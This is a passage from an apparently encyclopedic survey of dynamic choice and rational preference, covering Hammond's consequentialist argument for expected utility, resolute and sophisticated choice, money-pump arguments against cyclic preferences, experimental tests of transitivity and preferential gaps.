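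The proof also shows why Hammond requires every branch at a chance point to have a positive probability. If p could be 0, both mixtures would be Z. Since Z ≽ Z, it would follow that X ≽ Y for any X and Y, so the agent would be indifferent between all lotteries.

Conversely, any ordering that satisfies independence generates behaviour that meets all three premises. The premises therefore do not imply expected utility maximisation. They allow an agent to make the best consequence as probable as possible and consider the second best only to break ties. To exclude such an agent, Hammond adds a continuity premise, under which a move that stays permitted while the probabilities in a tree approach some limit is also permitted at the limit. An agent who meets all four premises maximises expected utility.

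In *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, Hammond (2022) restates the theorem for agents who avoid consequences they could have known they would regret. He illustrates this kind of regret with a story from the statistician Leonard Savage, who had expressed Allais's preferences before noticing that they violated independence. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio for another $93.85, which seems small next to the price of the car. Then he realises that he would not pay that much for a radio if he already owned the car.

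Hammond says that the theorem excludes preferences on which some consequences are incomparable. That is true of the relation ≽ in the proof, but ≽ is complete by definition. The theorem does exclude the behaviour that usually goes with a gap. The agent who follows maximality and has a gap between B and each of A and A⁻ is permitted to choose B from all three, and to choose A⁻ from {A⁻, B}. If she first chooses between taking A and moving on to that pair, permitted moves can lead her to A⁻, which she is not permitted to choose from the full menu. But another agent could have the same gap and always choose B over A and A⁻. If all her choices fit some ordering that satisfies independence, she meets Hammond's premises, although she has never judged B to be better than A.

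Levi describes Hammond's hope that much of the controversy over ordering and independence would end once people saw what follows from an assumption they already accept. Hammond is more modest in *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games*, where he says that his arguments do not really justify expected utility theory and only show that its critics need to explain how to choose in decision trees.

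### Which premise to give up

The agent who wants to toss the coin and then takes the million has to violate one of the premises. If she is naive or sophisticated, she satisfies consistency in subtrees, because she chooses after the event as she would if that choice were the whole tree. But she violates consequentialism, because she does not end up with the one-in-three chance of $3 million, which she would choose if offered all the lotteries at once. The resolute agent does end up with it, so she satisfies consequentialism. She violates consistency in subtrees, because she tosses the coin after the event but would take the million if that choice were the whole tree.

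Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, also rejects consistency in subtrees, which he calls "consequentialism". His reason, quoted by Gul and Lantto (1990) in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, is that a risk the agent has run is gone "in the sense of having been consumed", not in the sense of being irrelevant. The agent in the example has just lived through a one-in-three risk of getting nothing. Her preference at the later choice should take that risk into account, so she should compare the million and the coin toss as parts of the lotteries she faced at the start. She then still prefers the coin toss and carries out her plan without any struggle.

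Machina's best-known illustration is a mother with one treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat outright to either child, but once the coin has landed, she gives the treat to the winner without tossing again. Her decision not to toss again seems right, though perhaps only because the first toss made the result fair. Gul and Lantto suspect that the example is about fairness and matters less to a general theory of choice under risk. Fairness isn't at stake when a choice between a million dollars and a coin toss affects only the person choosing.

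They look instead for premises that Machina could accept. Suppose that every option at a later point was already available at the start, and that one of them was the best option then. Reaching that point cannot disappoint or elate the agent, since she has kept the best option and gained no new ones. So she should still be willing to choose that option. Another premise is that the best choice at one point should not depend on her plans for another. If it is optimal to drive to work in rain and cycle in sunshine, and equally optimal to take the bus in rain and walk in sunshine, then it should also be optimal to drive in rain and walk in sunshine.

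Gul and Lantto prove that each of these premises is equivalent to betweenness for an agent who has a continuous ordering and always prefers better chances of better prizes. Betweenness means that if she is indifferent between two lotteries, she is also indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two. This condition is weaker than independence, and the agent in the example can satisfy it. An agent can therefore have an ordering and satisfy these premises without maximizing expected utility.

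McClennen (1990), in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, defends resolute choice. According to *Do Dynamic-Choice "Exploitation" Arguments Justify the Standard Rationality Axioms of Decision Theory?*, he questions two premises of the money-pump arguments: separability and plan reduction, which is roughly the idea that a plan is worth exactly as much as the lottery it leads to. McClennen, as quoted by Lotito, writes that the resolute agent treats her first evaluation "as dispositive of evaluation in the future". *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* likens this to what AI alignment researchers call "updatelessness".

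A related complaint is that money-pump arguments assume agents without memory. An agent who remembers what she has given up could refuse any trade that would complete the pump. Under separability, however, she can remember every earlier offer and use it as evidence about what will happen next, but a lost option gives her no reason to choose differently among those that remain. The complaint therefore amounts to rejecting separability, and it needs the same defence as resolute choice.

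### Is it irrational to stick to the plan?

Gustafsson argues that an agent who tosses the coin when she prefers the million acts against the balance of her reasons. A full description of the outcomes includes everything she cares about, so her preference at the later choice already reflects all her reasons. McClennen's defenders can reply that keeping to the plan serves her ends, because the plan gives her a better prospect than she would have had without it. Gustafsson accepts that this is a reason to adopt the plan, but says that it no longer applies at the later choice, when the alternative to tossing the coin is a million dollars rather than the fee or the less attractive lottery.

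The point is hard to reject for this agent. The one-in-three chance of $3 million that attracted her to the plan no longer exists, and she can have what she now prefers. Resolute choice looks better in cases of temptation, such as that of Ulysses, who can dismiss his later wish as an effect of the Sirens' song. She can't dismiss her present preference in this way, because both of her preferences are her own and neither has changed.

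The resolute agent is $100 richer than the sophisticated one in every case, whether we judge from the start of the tree or the end. The sophisticated agent would gladly pay to become resolute. Gustafsson replies that if she can bind herself, or change her preferences to fit the plan, then doing so is another option at the start and belongs in the tree. We can attach a cost to it, and if the cost is high enough, she will go back to paying the fee. He adds that if she has to change her preferences to avoid being exploited, that is evidence against her original preferences.

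This reply works against an agent who still has to acquire her resolve. It is less effective against someone who already tends to keep to her plans, since she already has the resolve she needs. Gustafsson can still call her later choice irrational, but only because he thinks her reason for the plan lapsed once the options she passed up were gone. This view assumes separability, which McClennen denies. Gustafsson makes separability attractive, but he does not derive it from anything that a resolute agent must accept.

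The charge of acting against her preference also does not apply to Machina's agent, because she prefers the coin toss at that point. To criticize her, Gustafsson would have to say that it is irrational to care about a risk that is over. He says something similar about agents who care about having made a plan or having been money-pumped, and in both cases he treats the past as a sunk cost.

Hammond can allow for such concerns. If it matters to the agent that she kept a resolution, he includes that in the consequences, and he could do the same for the risks she has run. He admits that consequentialism becomes a tautology if anything can count as a consequence, and would rather argue about which consequences are relevant. But the richer descriptions undermine his first premise. The proof requires that the agent could face a choice between any two consequences alone, and with these descriptions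 some of those choices are impossible. For example, "a million dollars after escaping a one-in-three risk of nothing" cannot be the outcome of a tree that contains no such risk. The last apple caused the same difficulty for choices from menus. The theorem is therefore strongest for an agent who does not care how she came to face her options, and Machina and McClennen can say that their agents do care.

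A milder form of plan-keeping never requires the agent to act against a preference, so it avoids Gustafsson's main objection. It does not help here, because she prefers the million, but it can help an agent who has gaps in her preferences.

### What the relation represents under each rule

If an agent's preferences form an ordering that satisfies independence, the naive, sophisticated and resolute rules lead to equally good results. Suppose the best plan at the start involved taking Y at some later point where she preferred X. By independence, replacing Y with X at that point would give her a better plan, so the original plan could not have been the best. One relation over lotteries therefore represents her choice of plan, each step she takes, and the lottery she ends up with.

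Without independence, these can differ. A naive agent's relation represents the plan she favours at each point and the choice she makes at the last one, but not the overall result, which may be worse, by the same relation, than another lottery she could have had. A sophisticated agent's relation also represents her last choice, but her earlier choices depend on the shape of the tree as well. In the example, she would choose the coin-toss ticket over the same ticket less $100 if she could have either for certain, but she ends up with the ticket less $100 when both are available in the tree. No relation over lotteries could represent the results of her choices in every tree, because trees that offer the same lotteries can lead her to different ones. A myopic agent's relation represents only each trade taken separately.

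The resolute agent's preference relation represents the overall result as long as we apply it at the start of the tree, but it doesn't represent her later steps. To predict those, we need to know which plan she adopted, and so how she ranked whole plans before the first chance event. If she accepts plan reduction, we can work out that ranking from her preferences between lotteries. Otherwise, she may prefer one of two plans that lead to the same lottery, and we need a separate relation over plans. We need something similar for Machina's agent, because her preference between the million and the coin toss depends on the risks she has already run.

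An observer who sees only part of a tree can therefore infer the opposite of a resolute agent's preferences. Someone who arrives after the chance event will see her turn down a million dollars for a coin toss, and may conclude that she prefers the coin toss. If she had faced the same two options as her first choice, she would have taken the million.

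## Cycles, intransitive indifference and the money pump

An agent whose preferences form an ordering can still lose money if she violates independence. The oldest money pump relies on a more basic fault, a cycle of strict preferences. It began as a story about an academic job offer.

### The dean and the three contracts

In *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (1955), Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes describe a Mr. S. who can become a full professor at $5,000 a year (A), an associate professor at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professor at $6,000 (C). He prefers A to B because the higher rank matters more to him than $500, and he prefers B to C for the same reason. But he prefers C to A because the extra $1,000 outweighs the difference in rank.

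*Money-Pump Arguments* retells the story with a dean who gives a professor contract A and then offers to exchange it. The professor can pay $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and a third $20 to swap B for A. He accepts each offer because he prefers the new contract to the one he has. He ends up with contract A again, $60 poorer, and the dean offers him C again.

Davidson and colleagues, who credit the idea of the bribes to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation, used it only to support their main argument, which was that Mr. S. cannot choose rationally among the three jobs because whichever he takes, he prefers another. Rabinowicz replies in *Money Pump with Foresight* that a preference between two jobs need only govern a choice between those two. Someone with a cycle may still have a sensible way of choosing from all three, and Rabinowicz calls such a cycle benign. But that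 does not protect the professor from the dean, who offers him only two contracts at a time.

The money pump argument requires only one payment. Let A⁻ be contract A less $20, and suppose the professor prefers A⁻ to B and C to A⁻. The dean offers C for A, then B for C, then A⁻ for B, and stops as soon as the professor refuses. A myopic professor accepts all three offers and ends up with A⁻, $20 worse off than if he had refused the first.

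But if the dean alone knows what is coming, the professor's loss may be due only to ignorance. Suppose instead that the professor knows the whole sequence and uses backward induction.

1. At the third offer he would swap B for A⁻, which he prefers.
2. At the second offer, accepting would therefore lead to A⁻, while refusing leaves him with C. He prefers C, so he would refuse.
3. At the first offer, accepting leads to C and refusing leaves him with A. He prefers C, so he accepts.

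He trades once, pays nothing and ends up with a job he prefers to the one he had. Rabinowicz shows that this holds for any pump of this form, however many options and rounds it has. The agent can end the dealing by refusing the first offer, and he correctly predicts the result of accepting it, so he accepts only if he prefers that result to what he has.

### A dean who won't take no for an answer

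The professor escapes the pump because his refusal ends the offers. In Rabinowicz's modified pump, the dean makes exactly three offers regardless, and whenever the professor refuses one, the dean repeats it at the next stage. What the professor ends up with now depends only on how many times he trades.

| Trades | Final contract |
|---|---|
| 0 | A |
| 1 | C |
| 2 | B |
| 3 | A⁻ |

At the last stage he accepts, whatever he is holding. Refusing at the second stage would therefore mean one trade fewer in total. If he has already traded once, he is choosing between three trades and two, and he accepts because he prefers A⁻ to B. If he has not traded yet, he is choosing between two trades and one, and he accepts because he prefers B to C. At the first stage he can foresee that he will accept both later offers, so he is again choosing between three trades and two. He therefore accepts all three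 offers and pays.

This reasoning includes predictions about what the agent would do after a mistake. Gustafsson describes a professor who expects that if he accepted the first offer, he would refuse the other two and end up with C. If he refused the first offer, he expects he would accept the other two and get B. He prefers B to C, so he refuses the first offer and never pays. He predicts that he would refuse offers irrationally, but only after accepting the first one, which would itself be irrational given his predictions. To rule out such predictions, we would have to insist that a rational agent keeps trusting himself to choose rationally even after he has acted irrationally.

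Rabinowicz suggested that an agent in a short sequence could dismiss an earlier mistake as a one-off. In *A Deluxe Money Pump*, Dougherty replies that some agents have less confidence in themselves, and that two mistakes in a row may look like a habit.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) avoid the problem in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* by reversing the order of the offers. In their Upfront Money Pump, the professor holds A, and the dean first offers to go away for $20, which would leave the professor with A⁻. If the professor refuses, the dean offers B for A, and if he refuses that, C for A. Accepting any offer ends the dealing. The professor would accept the last offer because he prefers C to A. He would therefore accept the second, since refusing it would lead to C and he prefers B to C. Refusing the first offer would then lead to B, and he prefers A⁻ to B, so he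 pays the $20, although he could have kept A by refusing every offer.

This pump requires only that he stays rational, and expects to, at points he can reach without an irrational choice. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose he could reach the third offer without an irrational choice. At the second offer he would then expect to take C at the third, and since he prefers B to C, refusing B would be irrational, which contradicts the supposition. Now suppose he could reach the second offer without an irrational choice. He would still be rational there, so he would take B, since refusing it is irrational. At the first offer he would then know that refusing to pay leads to B, and he prefers A⁻ to B. Refusing to pay is therefore irrational. The proof assumes nothing about how he behaves after an irrational choice.

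The same proof fails for the repeated offers. If refusing the first offer is rational, the professor will end up with B. To get a contradiction, we would have to show that accepting it would lead to A⁻. But accepting might be irrational, and if it is, we can't assume that he would choose rationally afterwards.

The Upfront Money Pump works for cycles of any length and can be ruinous. If a difference of one cent never reverses any of the preferences in the cycle, the dean can go round the cycle many times, adding a cent to the price at each step back from the last offer, until the professor pays more than $1,000,000 at the start.

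Dougherty's money pump doesn't use backward induction. Jones has a pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate ice cream, and her preferences among the flavours are cyclical. A seller offers to swap one of her pints for a flavour she prefers, for a small fee, and then makes two more such offers that complete the cycle. She does better to accept each offer whatever she does about the others, but if she accepts all three, she ends up with the same pints and less money. As Dougherty admits, this works only if her preference between two flavours doesn't depend on how much ice cream she already has. Her decisions must also have no effect on one another. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz doubt that we can assume this, because an irrational choice now could make her less rational later.

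The philosopher Arif Ahmed has defended cyclic preferences with a rule called self-regulation. It tells the agent to avoid, if possible, any move that could lead by permissible steps to a result he would not have chosen from everything available at the start. The professor would not choose A⁻ when A is available, so he refuses to pay. Gustafsson replies that the proof by contradiction still applies to the professor, and also constructs a pump that self-regulation does not stop. Suppose the professor will get one of the three contracts by lot, with an equal chance of each. After the draw, the dean will offer to exchange the professor's contract for the one he prefers to it, for $40. The professor would accept in every case, which would leave his chances of each contract unchanged and make him $40 poorer. He can instead pay $20 now to prevent the offer. He would not have chosen either result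 at the start, so self-regulation rules out neither option, and he pays the $20.

### What the argument assumes

Gustafsson's argument that rational preferences contain no cycles has six premises:

- The agent uses backward induction at points he can reach without irrational choices.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could keep for free by walking away.
- If an agent strictly prefers X to Y, some souring of X is still better than Y by his lights.
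- Separability holds.
- The sequence of offers is possible.
- If preferences force an agent to be irrational in one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.

The resolute agent rejects separability. The last premise matters just as much, because most people with cyclical preferences will never meet such a dean. Gustafsson defends it by arguing that whether someone is rational should not depend on luck, including luck in the situations they face. He accepts that this makes the argument useless as financial advice, and he does not claim that people with cyclical preferences tend to do badly. To predict that agents will lose these preferences through experience, one therefore needs a further premise about which offers they are likely to receive.

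Rabinowicz doubts that exploitability proves irrationality, because we should also ask whether an attitude is well grounded. He imagines a woman who expects someone to brainwash her into doubting a hypothesis H. She thinks there is a one-in-five chance that her probability for H will drop to ½, and her present probability for H, given that this happens, is ¾. A bookmaker sells her two bets that she considers fair. The first costs $1 and pays $5 if her probability for H drops to ½. The second costs $15 and pays $20 if H is true, with a refund if her probability does not drop. If it does drop, she will gladly sell the second bet back for $10, so she gains $4 on the first bet and loses $5 on the second. If it does not drop, she loses the $1 she paid for the first bet. She therefore loses a dollar either way, and she can't always avoid this by looking ahead. If the bookmaker will offer the last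 deal whatever she does, and adds a small bonus to each bet, backward induction leads her to accept everything. Yet she seems right to distrust her future opinion, even though she can be exploited.

Rabinowicz concedes that a cycle is different, since the professor does not expect his judgement to get worse. But he still thinks rationality applies to single decisions, and compares the professor to a married couple who share their property and decide separately what to do with it. Suppose the wife ranks y above x and x above z, while her husband ranks z above y. Someone can pump the couple even though neither of them has cyclic preferences. The couple lose money because they disagree, but disagreement does not explain the professor's loss, since he has the same preferences at every stage and knows what he has done so far. The comparison shows that people can be exploited without any of them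 being at fault, but it does not excuse the professor.

The premise that every strict preference has a price blocks the reply that the professor might prefer never to pay. The premise seems to exclude an agent who cares only about things that come in indivisible units. Suppose his preference for X over Y is worth less to him than the smallest coin. Gustafsson suggests charging him a small chance of losing the coin instead. The dean then gets the money only some of the time, but still risks nothing. This change doesn't help with preferences that are only tie-breakers, such as a taste for blue pens over red ones in someone who would not accept any risk of losing a cent for a blue pen. However, the Upfront Money Pump includes only one payment, and the dean can start anywhere in the cycle. An agent therefore escapes only if none of the preferences in his cycle has a price. Mr. S. trades rank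 against salary, so at least one of his does.

A further objection is that the argument proves too much. Suppose someone offers an agent with impeccable preferences an endless series of trades, each for a little more money than the last. If she never stops, they will take back all the money and charge her a fee. She seems to have a reason to continue at each step, but if she always does, she pays for nothing. Gustafsson replies that backward induction cannot require this. If it required her to accept every later offer, she would foresee the fee at the first offer and refuse. But wherever she stops, she passes up a sure gain. If that were enough to show irrationality, no preference for more money would be rational, so the argument counts only paying for what one could have kept as irrational.

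### Ties that do not add up

The coffee drinker who cares only about taste prefers three lumps to one but is indifferent between two lumps and either one or three, so she has no cycle of strict preferences. The Upfront Money Pump fails against her. Suppose she has three lumps and is offered, in order, the chance to pay a cent to be left alone, to switch to one lump, and to switch to two. At the last offer she might keep three lumps or take two. She considers neither outcome worse than one lump or than three lumps less a cent, so she refuses the first two offers.

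Davidson and colleagues object that someone with such preferences will swap her way from one end of the series to the other, because she regards neighbouring options as equivalent. The drinker could go from three lumps to two and from two to one, and end up with a cup she likes less than the first. But she could also refuse, since she is indifferent at each step. A forcing money pump, in which her preferences require every losing step, is harder to construct.

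Gustafsson's first method breaks the ties with small payments.

1. She prefers three lumps to one, so she would still prefer three lumps for 2¢ to one lump for free.
2. She is indifferent between two lumps and three when both are free, so she prefers two lumps for free to three lumps for 2¢.
3. That preference also has a price, so she would prefer two lumps for 1¢ to three lumps for 2¢.
4. She is indifferent between one lump and two when both are free, so she prefers one lump for free to two lumps for 1¢.

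She now prefers one free lump to two lumps for 1¢, two for 1¢ to three for 2¢, and three for 2¢ to one free lump. This is a cycle of strict preferences, and the Upfront Money Pump applies to it.

Steps 2 and 4 assume that if two options tie, any souring of one makes the other better. That is a special case of transitivity, so the argument assumes part of what it is meant to prove. Someone might be indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and still be indifferent if the Boston trip cost a dollar. Gustafsson responds that indifference which survives sourings behaves just like a preferential gap, and is open to a version of the money pump against gaps. His response therefore relies on a different and more contested argument. The original argument applies more easily to the coffee drinker. If she cannot taste the difference between two cups and wants to keep her money,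 it is hard to see why she would not take the cheaper one.

A weaker assumption is enough if the preferences contain only one tie. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but is indifferent between A and C. Let C⁺ be slightly better than C but still worse than B. Gustafsson assumes only that improving C does not make it worse than A. The agent holds A and receives four offers in turn: A⁻, B, C⁺ and C. At the last offer she might take C or keep A, so she would accept C⁺ at the third, because it is better than C and at least as good as A. She would take B at the second because she prefers it to C⁺, and pay for A⁻ at the first because she prefers it to B. This version needs completeness to infer that C⁺ is at least as good as A from the fact that A is not better than C⁺.

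Gustafsson's second method uses a dominance principle. The agent should prefer one gamble to another if it is at least as good however a chance event turns out, and strictly better in some case with positive probability. For example, a die might decide how much sugar the drinker gets.

| Gamble | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | one lump | two lumps | three lumps |
| G2 | two lumps | three lumps | one lump |
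| G3 | three lumps | one lump | two lumps |

She is indifferent between what G1 and G2 give her unless the die lands on 5 or 6, when G1 gives her three lumps and G2 gives her one. By dominance she prefers G1 to G2, and for similar reasons she prefers G2 to G3 and G3 to G1. Her indifference therefore leads to a cycle of preferences, without assuming that a payment would break it. This seems the better argument, though some of its critics reject the dominance principle as well.

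In *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, Mongin (2012) accepts the principle but questions how widely it applies. The probabilities have to be the agent's own. If she is certain that the die will not land on 1 or 2, she has no reason to prefer G3 to G1, and the cycle disappears. A more serious problem is that her preferences may depend on the event. Mongin imagines a climber choosing among three mountains who doesn't know how fit he will be in a year. If he is very fit, all three will bore him equally, and if he is unfit, all three will be equally horrendous. He will prefer the highest to the lowest only if he is moderately fit, and even then he will be indifferent between the middle one and each of the others. Bets on his fitness then produce only one strict preference and no cycle. Using a roulette wheel instead does not remove his uncertainty about his fitness.

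These points limit the construction, but Gustafsson needs only one possible situation in which the preferences lead to a loss. A trader could wait until the climber knows that he is moderately fit, and then use a wheel they both trust.

Both methods also work for longer chains, and so support strong acyclicity, the condition that no cycle of "at least as preferred as" contains a strict preference. Every link in such a cycle is either a strict preference or a tie. The trader turns the ties into strict preferences, by sourings or by gambles, and then makes the upfront series of offers. Each step compares only neighbours in the cycle, so the argument does not need completeness. Strong acyclicity is equivalent to transitivity if the agent's preferences are complete, and weaker if they are not. Bossert, Sprumont and Suzumura claimed in 2005 that strong acyclicity is exactly what an agent needs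 to avoid money pumps. Gustafsson disagrees, because there are pumps for agents who satisfy it but violate completeness or independence.

### Good reasons for a cycle

People can arrive at cyclic preferences by steps that each look sensible. Rabinowicz gives George Schumm's example of three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each containing a red, a blue and a green ball. The buyer can tell two shades of a colour apart only if they differ enough. The only red balls she can tell apart are those in the first and third boxes, and she prefers the one in the first. The only blue balls she can tell apart are those in the first and second boxes, and she prefers the one in the second. The only green balls she can tell apart are those in the second and third boxes, and she prefers the one in the third. If she prefers a box that is better in one colour and looks the same in the others, she prefers the second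 box to the first, the third to the second and the first to the third.

Another of Rabinowicz's examples is a lawn that people cross to save time. One more crossing never does visible damage, so each seems worth it. But enough crossings ruin the lawn, and the time saved does not make up for that.

Warren Quinn's self-torturer, from 1990, is the best-known case of this type. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he may receive $10,000 for moving up one setting, but he can never move down. He cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next, so each week he seems to have good reason to take the money. At the highest settings he would be in so much pain that he would give back all the money to return to 0. He therefore prefers each setting, with its added money, to the one below it, but prefers 0 to 1,000.

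Quinn thought the man could be rational despite his cycle, provided he chose a reasonable stopping point in advance and kept to it, which is a form of resolute choice. Without such a plan, he is vulnerable to the Upfront Money Pump. Suppose the device is off, and a trader asks for a dollar to leave it off for good. If the man refuses, the trader will offer him setting 1,000 with all the money that goes with it, then 999, and so on down to 1, and he can accept only one offer. At the last offer he would take setting 1 over 0, so at the offer before it he would take 2 over 1, and by the same reasoning he would take 1,000 at the first. He prefers paying the dollar to ending up at 1,000, so he pays, although he could have kept the device off for free by refusing everything.

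Backward induction also gives odd results on the original dial. Suppose, to simplify, that he prefers the higher of two settings if they are at most 149 steps apart, and the lower one otherwise. From 851 onwards he would continue to 1,000. At 850 he would stop, because 1,000 is too far above it. For the same reason, he would stop at 700, 550, 400, 250 and 100. Starting from 0, he would therefore go up to 100 and receive $1,000,000. If the dial went up to 1,050 instead, the stopping points would include 0, so he would never start and would receive nothing, even though he would not have used the fifty extra settings on either dial.

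The usual reply to Quinn is that the steps cannot all be harmless. Davidson and colleagues said that anyone who values the first member of such a series above the last must think that at least two neighbours differ in value, even if they can't tell which two. Gustafsson adds that neighbours can be told apart indirectly. For example, setting 40 might feel the same as 0 while 41 does not, which would distinguish 40 from 41. The self-torturer can answer that a difference he can detect only by comparison with a third setting does not hurt. This is a fair answer for any one step, but it doesn't explain why he is in pain at 1,000.

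Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels defend cycles that don't depend on imperceptible differences. Most people will judge a year of torture to be less bad than a much longer period of slightly milder pain. If we keep making the pain slightly milder and much longer, we eventually reach a mild ache that lasts for an immense time, which many people would judge to be better than the year of torture. Temkin and Rachels conclude that "worse than" is not transitive. If they are right, someone who always prefers the better option will have cyclic preferences, and a money pump would show at most that a person can lose money by having correct preferences.

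One way to resist the argument is to deny that more time can always make up for less intensity. If the total badness of a mild ache approaches a limit as the ache goes on, then at some point in the series the longer pain is not worse. The argument is persuasive because no particular step looks like the one to reject. But few of us have reliable intuitions about aches that last for millions of years, and the argument depends on such intuitions more than the case for transitivity does.

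Population ethics contains a similar cycle. Many people prefer a world of excellent lives to a much larger world where everyone's life is barely worth living. They prefer that larger world to a third world with the same people, in which some lives are excellent and the rest are slightly worse than those in the larger world but still worth living. And they don't mind turning the first world into the third by adding these worse lives, or even prefer to. Gustafsson considers an unusual escape from the money pump here. If people could not have existed with a different causal history, a trader could not offer the same extra people at different points in a decision tree, so the required sequence would be impossible. Gustafsson rejects that view of identity, but the case shows that the premise about possible sequences is not trivial.

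### Looking for cycles in the laboratory

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky published an experiment designed to produce cycles. He used five gambles, each with one prize.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Tversky showed the chances of winning as sectors of a disc, so that neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. He expected some people to ignore small differences in probability and choose the larger prize, but to choose the better chance when the difference was obvious. They would then choose a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e, but e over a. *Testing Transitivity of Preferences Using Linked Designs* illustrates how rules of this kind, called lexicographic semiorders, can account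 for intransitive preferences. Tversky tested eighteen students, selected the eight who seemed most likely to behave this way, and had each choose between the gambles in every pair twenty times.

People do not always make the same choice when offered the same pair of options, so Tversky counted an option as preferred if the person chose it at least half the time. By this measure, most of the eight participants had cyclic preferences.

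Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, re-examined Tversky's data along with more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and argued that this measure is unsound. Suppose a person's ranking varies between occasions and is equally likely to be a ≻ b ≻ c, b ≻ c ≻ a or c ≻ a ≻ b. She will choose a over b two thirds of the time, and likewise b over c and c over a. Her majority choices form a cycle even though each of her rankings is transitive.

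Adding the three probabilities gives a better test. Any strict ranking of three options agrees with one or two of the comparisons "a over b", "b over c" and "c over a". If all her rankings are transitive, the three probabilities must therefore sum to between 1 and 2. In the example they sum to exactly 2. If someone made each of these three choices 80% of the time, the sum would be 2.4, which no mixture of transitive rankings could explain. Regenwetter and colleagues found that many of the data sets collected to show intransitive choice were consistent with such mixtures.

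Someone with intransitive preferences can pass this test. A person who had one cycle half the time and the reverse cycle the other half would choose each option from each pair half the time and score 1.5. But later experiments give little support for cycles. According to *Risky Decision Making* (2016), three attempts to replicate Tversky's study, including one by Regenwetter and colleagues, did not reproduce the pattern. Ranyard, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, report that early replications agreed with Tversky but more recent work cast doubt on the evidence. They reviewed six replications of the lottery task and fitted a model that allows for transitive or intransitive preferences, depending on how people weigh differences in chances and prizes.

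A person with shifting rankings could still pay to trade in a circle, if each offer happened to arrive when she favoured it. Her loss would not show that she had cyclic preferences, because the money-pump argument assumes that preferences stay the same throughout. Davidson and colleagues wrote in 1955 that if we identify preferences with single choices, we can never establish how someone ranks more than two options, since each choice might come from a different, rational ranking. They thought it more plausible to treat a preference as a disposition that lasts for some time, and a choice as evidence of it.

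## Preferential gaps: options that are neither ranked nor tied

A person who takes an apple one day and an orange the next may have changed her ranking, be indifferent between the two, or have no ranking of them at all. A small improvement to one option can help to tell indifference from a preferential gap, as with the traveller's free breakfast.

Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, give the example of Patricia, who could become an artist or a banker. As an artist she would have a creative outlet and be her own employer. As a banker she would have financial stability and plenty of travel. The small-improvement argument concludes that she has a gap:

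1. Patricia prefers neither career to the other.
2. She prefers banking with an extra $1,000 in salary to banking without it.
3. She does not prefer the better-paid banking job to being an artist.
4. If she were indifferent between the two original careers, she would prefer the better-paid banking job to being an artist.
5. So she is not indifferent between them.

Step 4 relies on transitivity, so the same test would wrongly imply that the coffee drinker who cares only about taste has a preferential gap between one lump and two. But her ties arise because she cannot taste the differences, whereas Patricia can see that $1,000 is more than nothing.

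### Having to choose something

On the revealed-preference view, whichever career Patricia chooses counts as at least as preferred as the other. This makes her preferences complete by definition but does not give her an ordering. Suppose that as a trainee artist she would turn down banking with an extra $1,000, and as a trainee banker she would turn down art with an extra $1,000. If we read her choices as preferences, she finds art at least as preferred as better-paid banking, which she prefers to ordinary banking. She also finds ordinary banking at least as preferred as better-paid art, which she prefers to ordinary art. This circle contains two strict preferences, so it violates strong acyclicity.

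People do stick with what they have in this way. In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, Lederman (2023) notes that the economist Michael Mandler has explained this habit by gaps in people's psychological preferences, as distinct from the preferences their choices reveal.

Even if all of Patricia's choices fitted an ordering, that would not show that she had compared the careers, or that she ought to have. Several founders of the theory had doubts about requiring preferences to be complete. Kaivanto (2016), in *Ensemble Prospectism*, quotes von Neumann and Morgenstern, who called the completeness postulate "very dubious", and Robert Aumann, who called it "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms.

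### Incomparable, on a par, vague or unknown

Much of the philosophical debate about cases like Patricia's concerns which career is better for her, which is a different question from which she prefers. In *Hard Choices Made Harder*, Ryan Doody uses "ambivalence" for the psychological state and points out that it differs from a belief about how the options compare in value.

The simplest explanation is ignorance. Perhaps one career is better, or Patricia has a settled ranking, and she doesn't know it yet. Kaivanto treats choice with gaps as a problem of ignorance. If she prefers A⁺ to A and has not ranked B, there are three possible strict rankings: A⁺ over B over A, B over A⁺ over A, and A⁺ over A over B. A⁺ comes first in two of them, so he recommends A⁺ over B. But this depends on which options we list. If we add a hundred slightly worse versions of A, A⁺ comes first in 102 of 103 rankings,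 although we have learned nothing about B. It also seems wrong to assume there is always a ranking to discover. People who know a great deal about two careers and have thought about them for years may still prefer neither.

If the careers are incomparable, neither is better and they are not equally good, so there is no ranking to discover. The philosopher Joseph Raz regarded insensitivity to small improvements as the mark of incomparability.

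Ruth Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that two items can be "on a par", a positive relation in addition to "better", "worse" and "equally good". Part of her case is the chaining argument, which starts with a very bad painter, who was less creative than Mozart, and continues through a series of painters, each slightly better than the last, ending with Michelangelo. Chang argues that one small improvement cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable. If neither was more creative, and a small improvement in one would not make him more creative than the other, then some fourth relation must hold between them. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that "comparable with" is vague. This would make the argument resemble the ancient puzzle in which a single grain must be a heap because removing one grain never turns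 a heap into something else.

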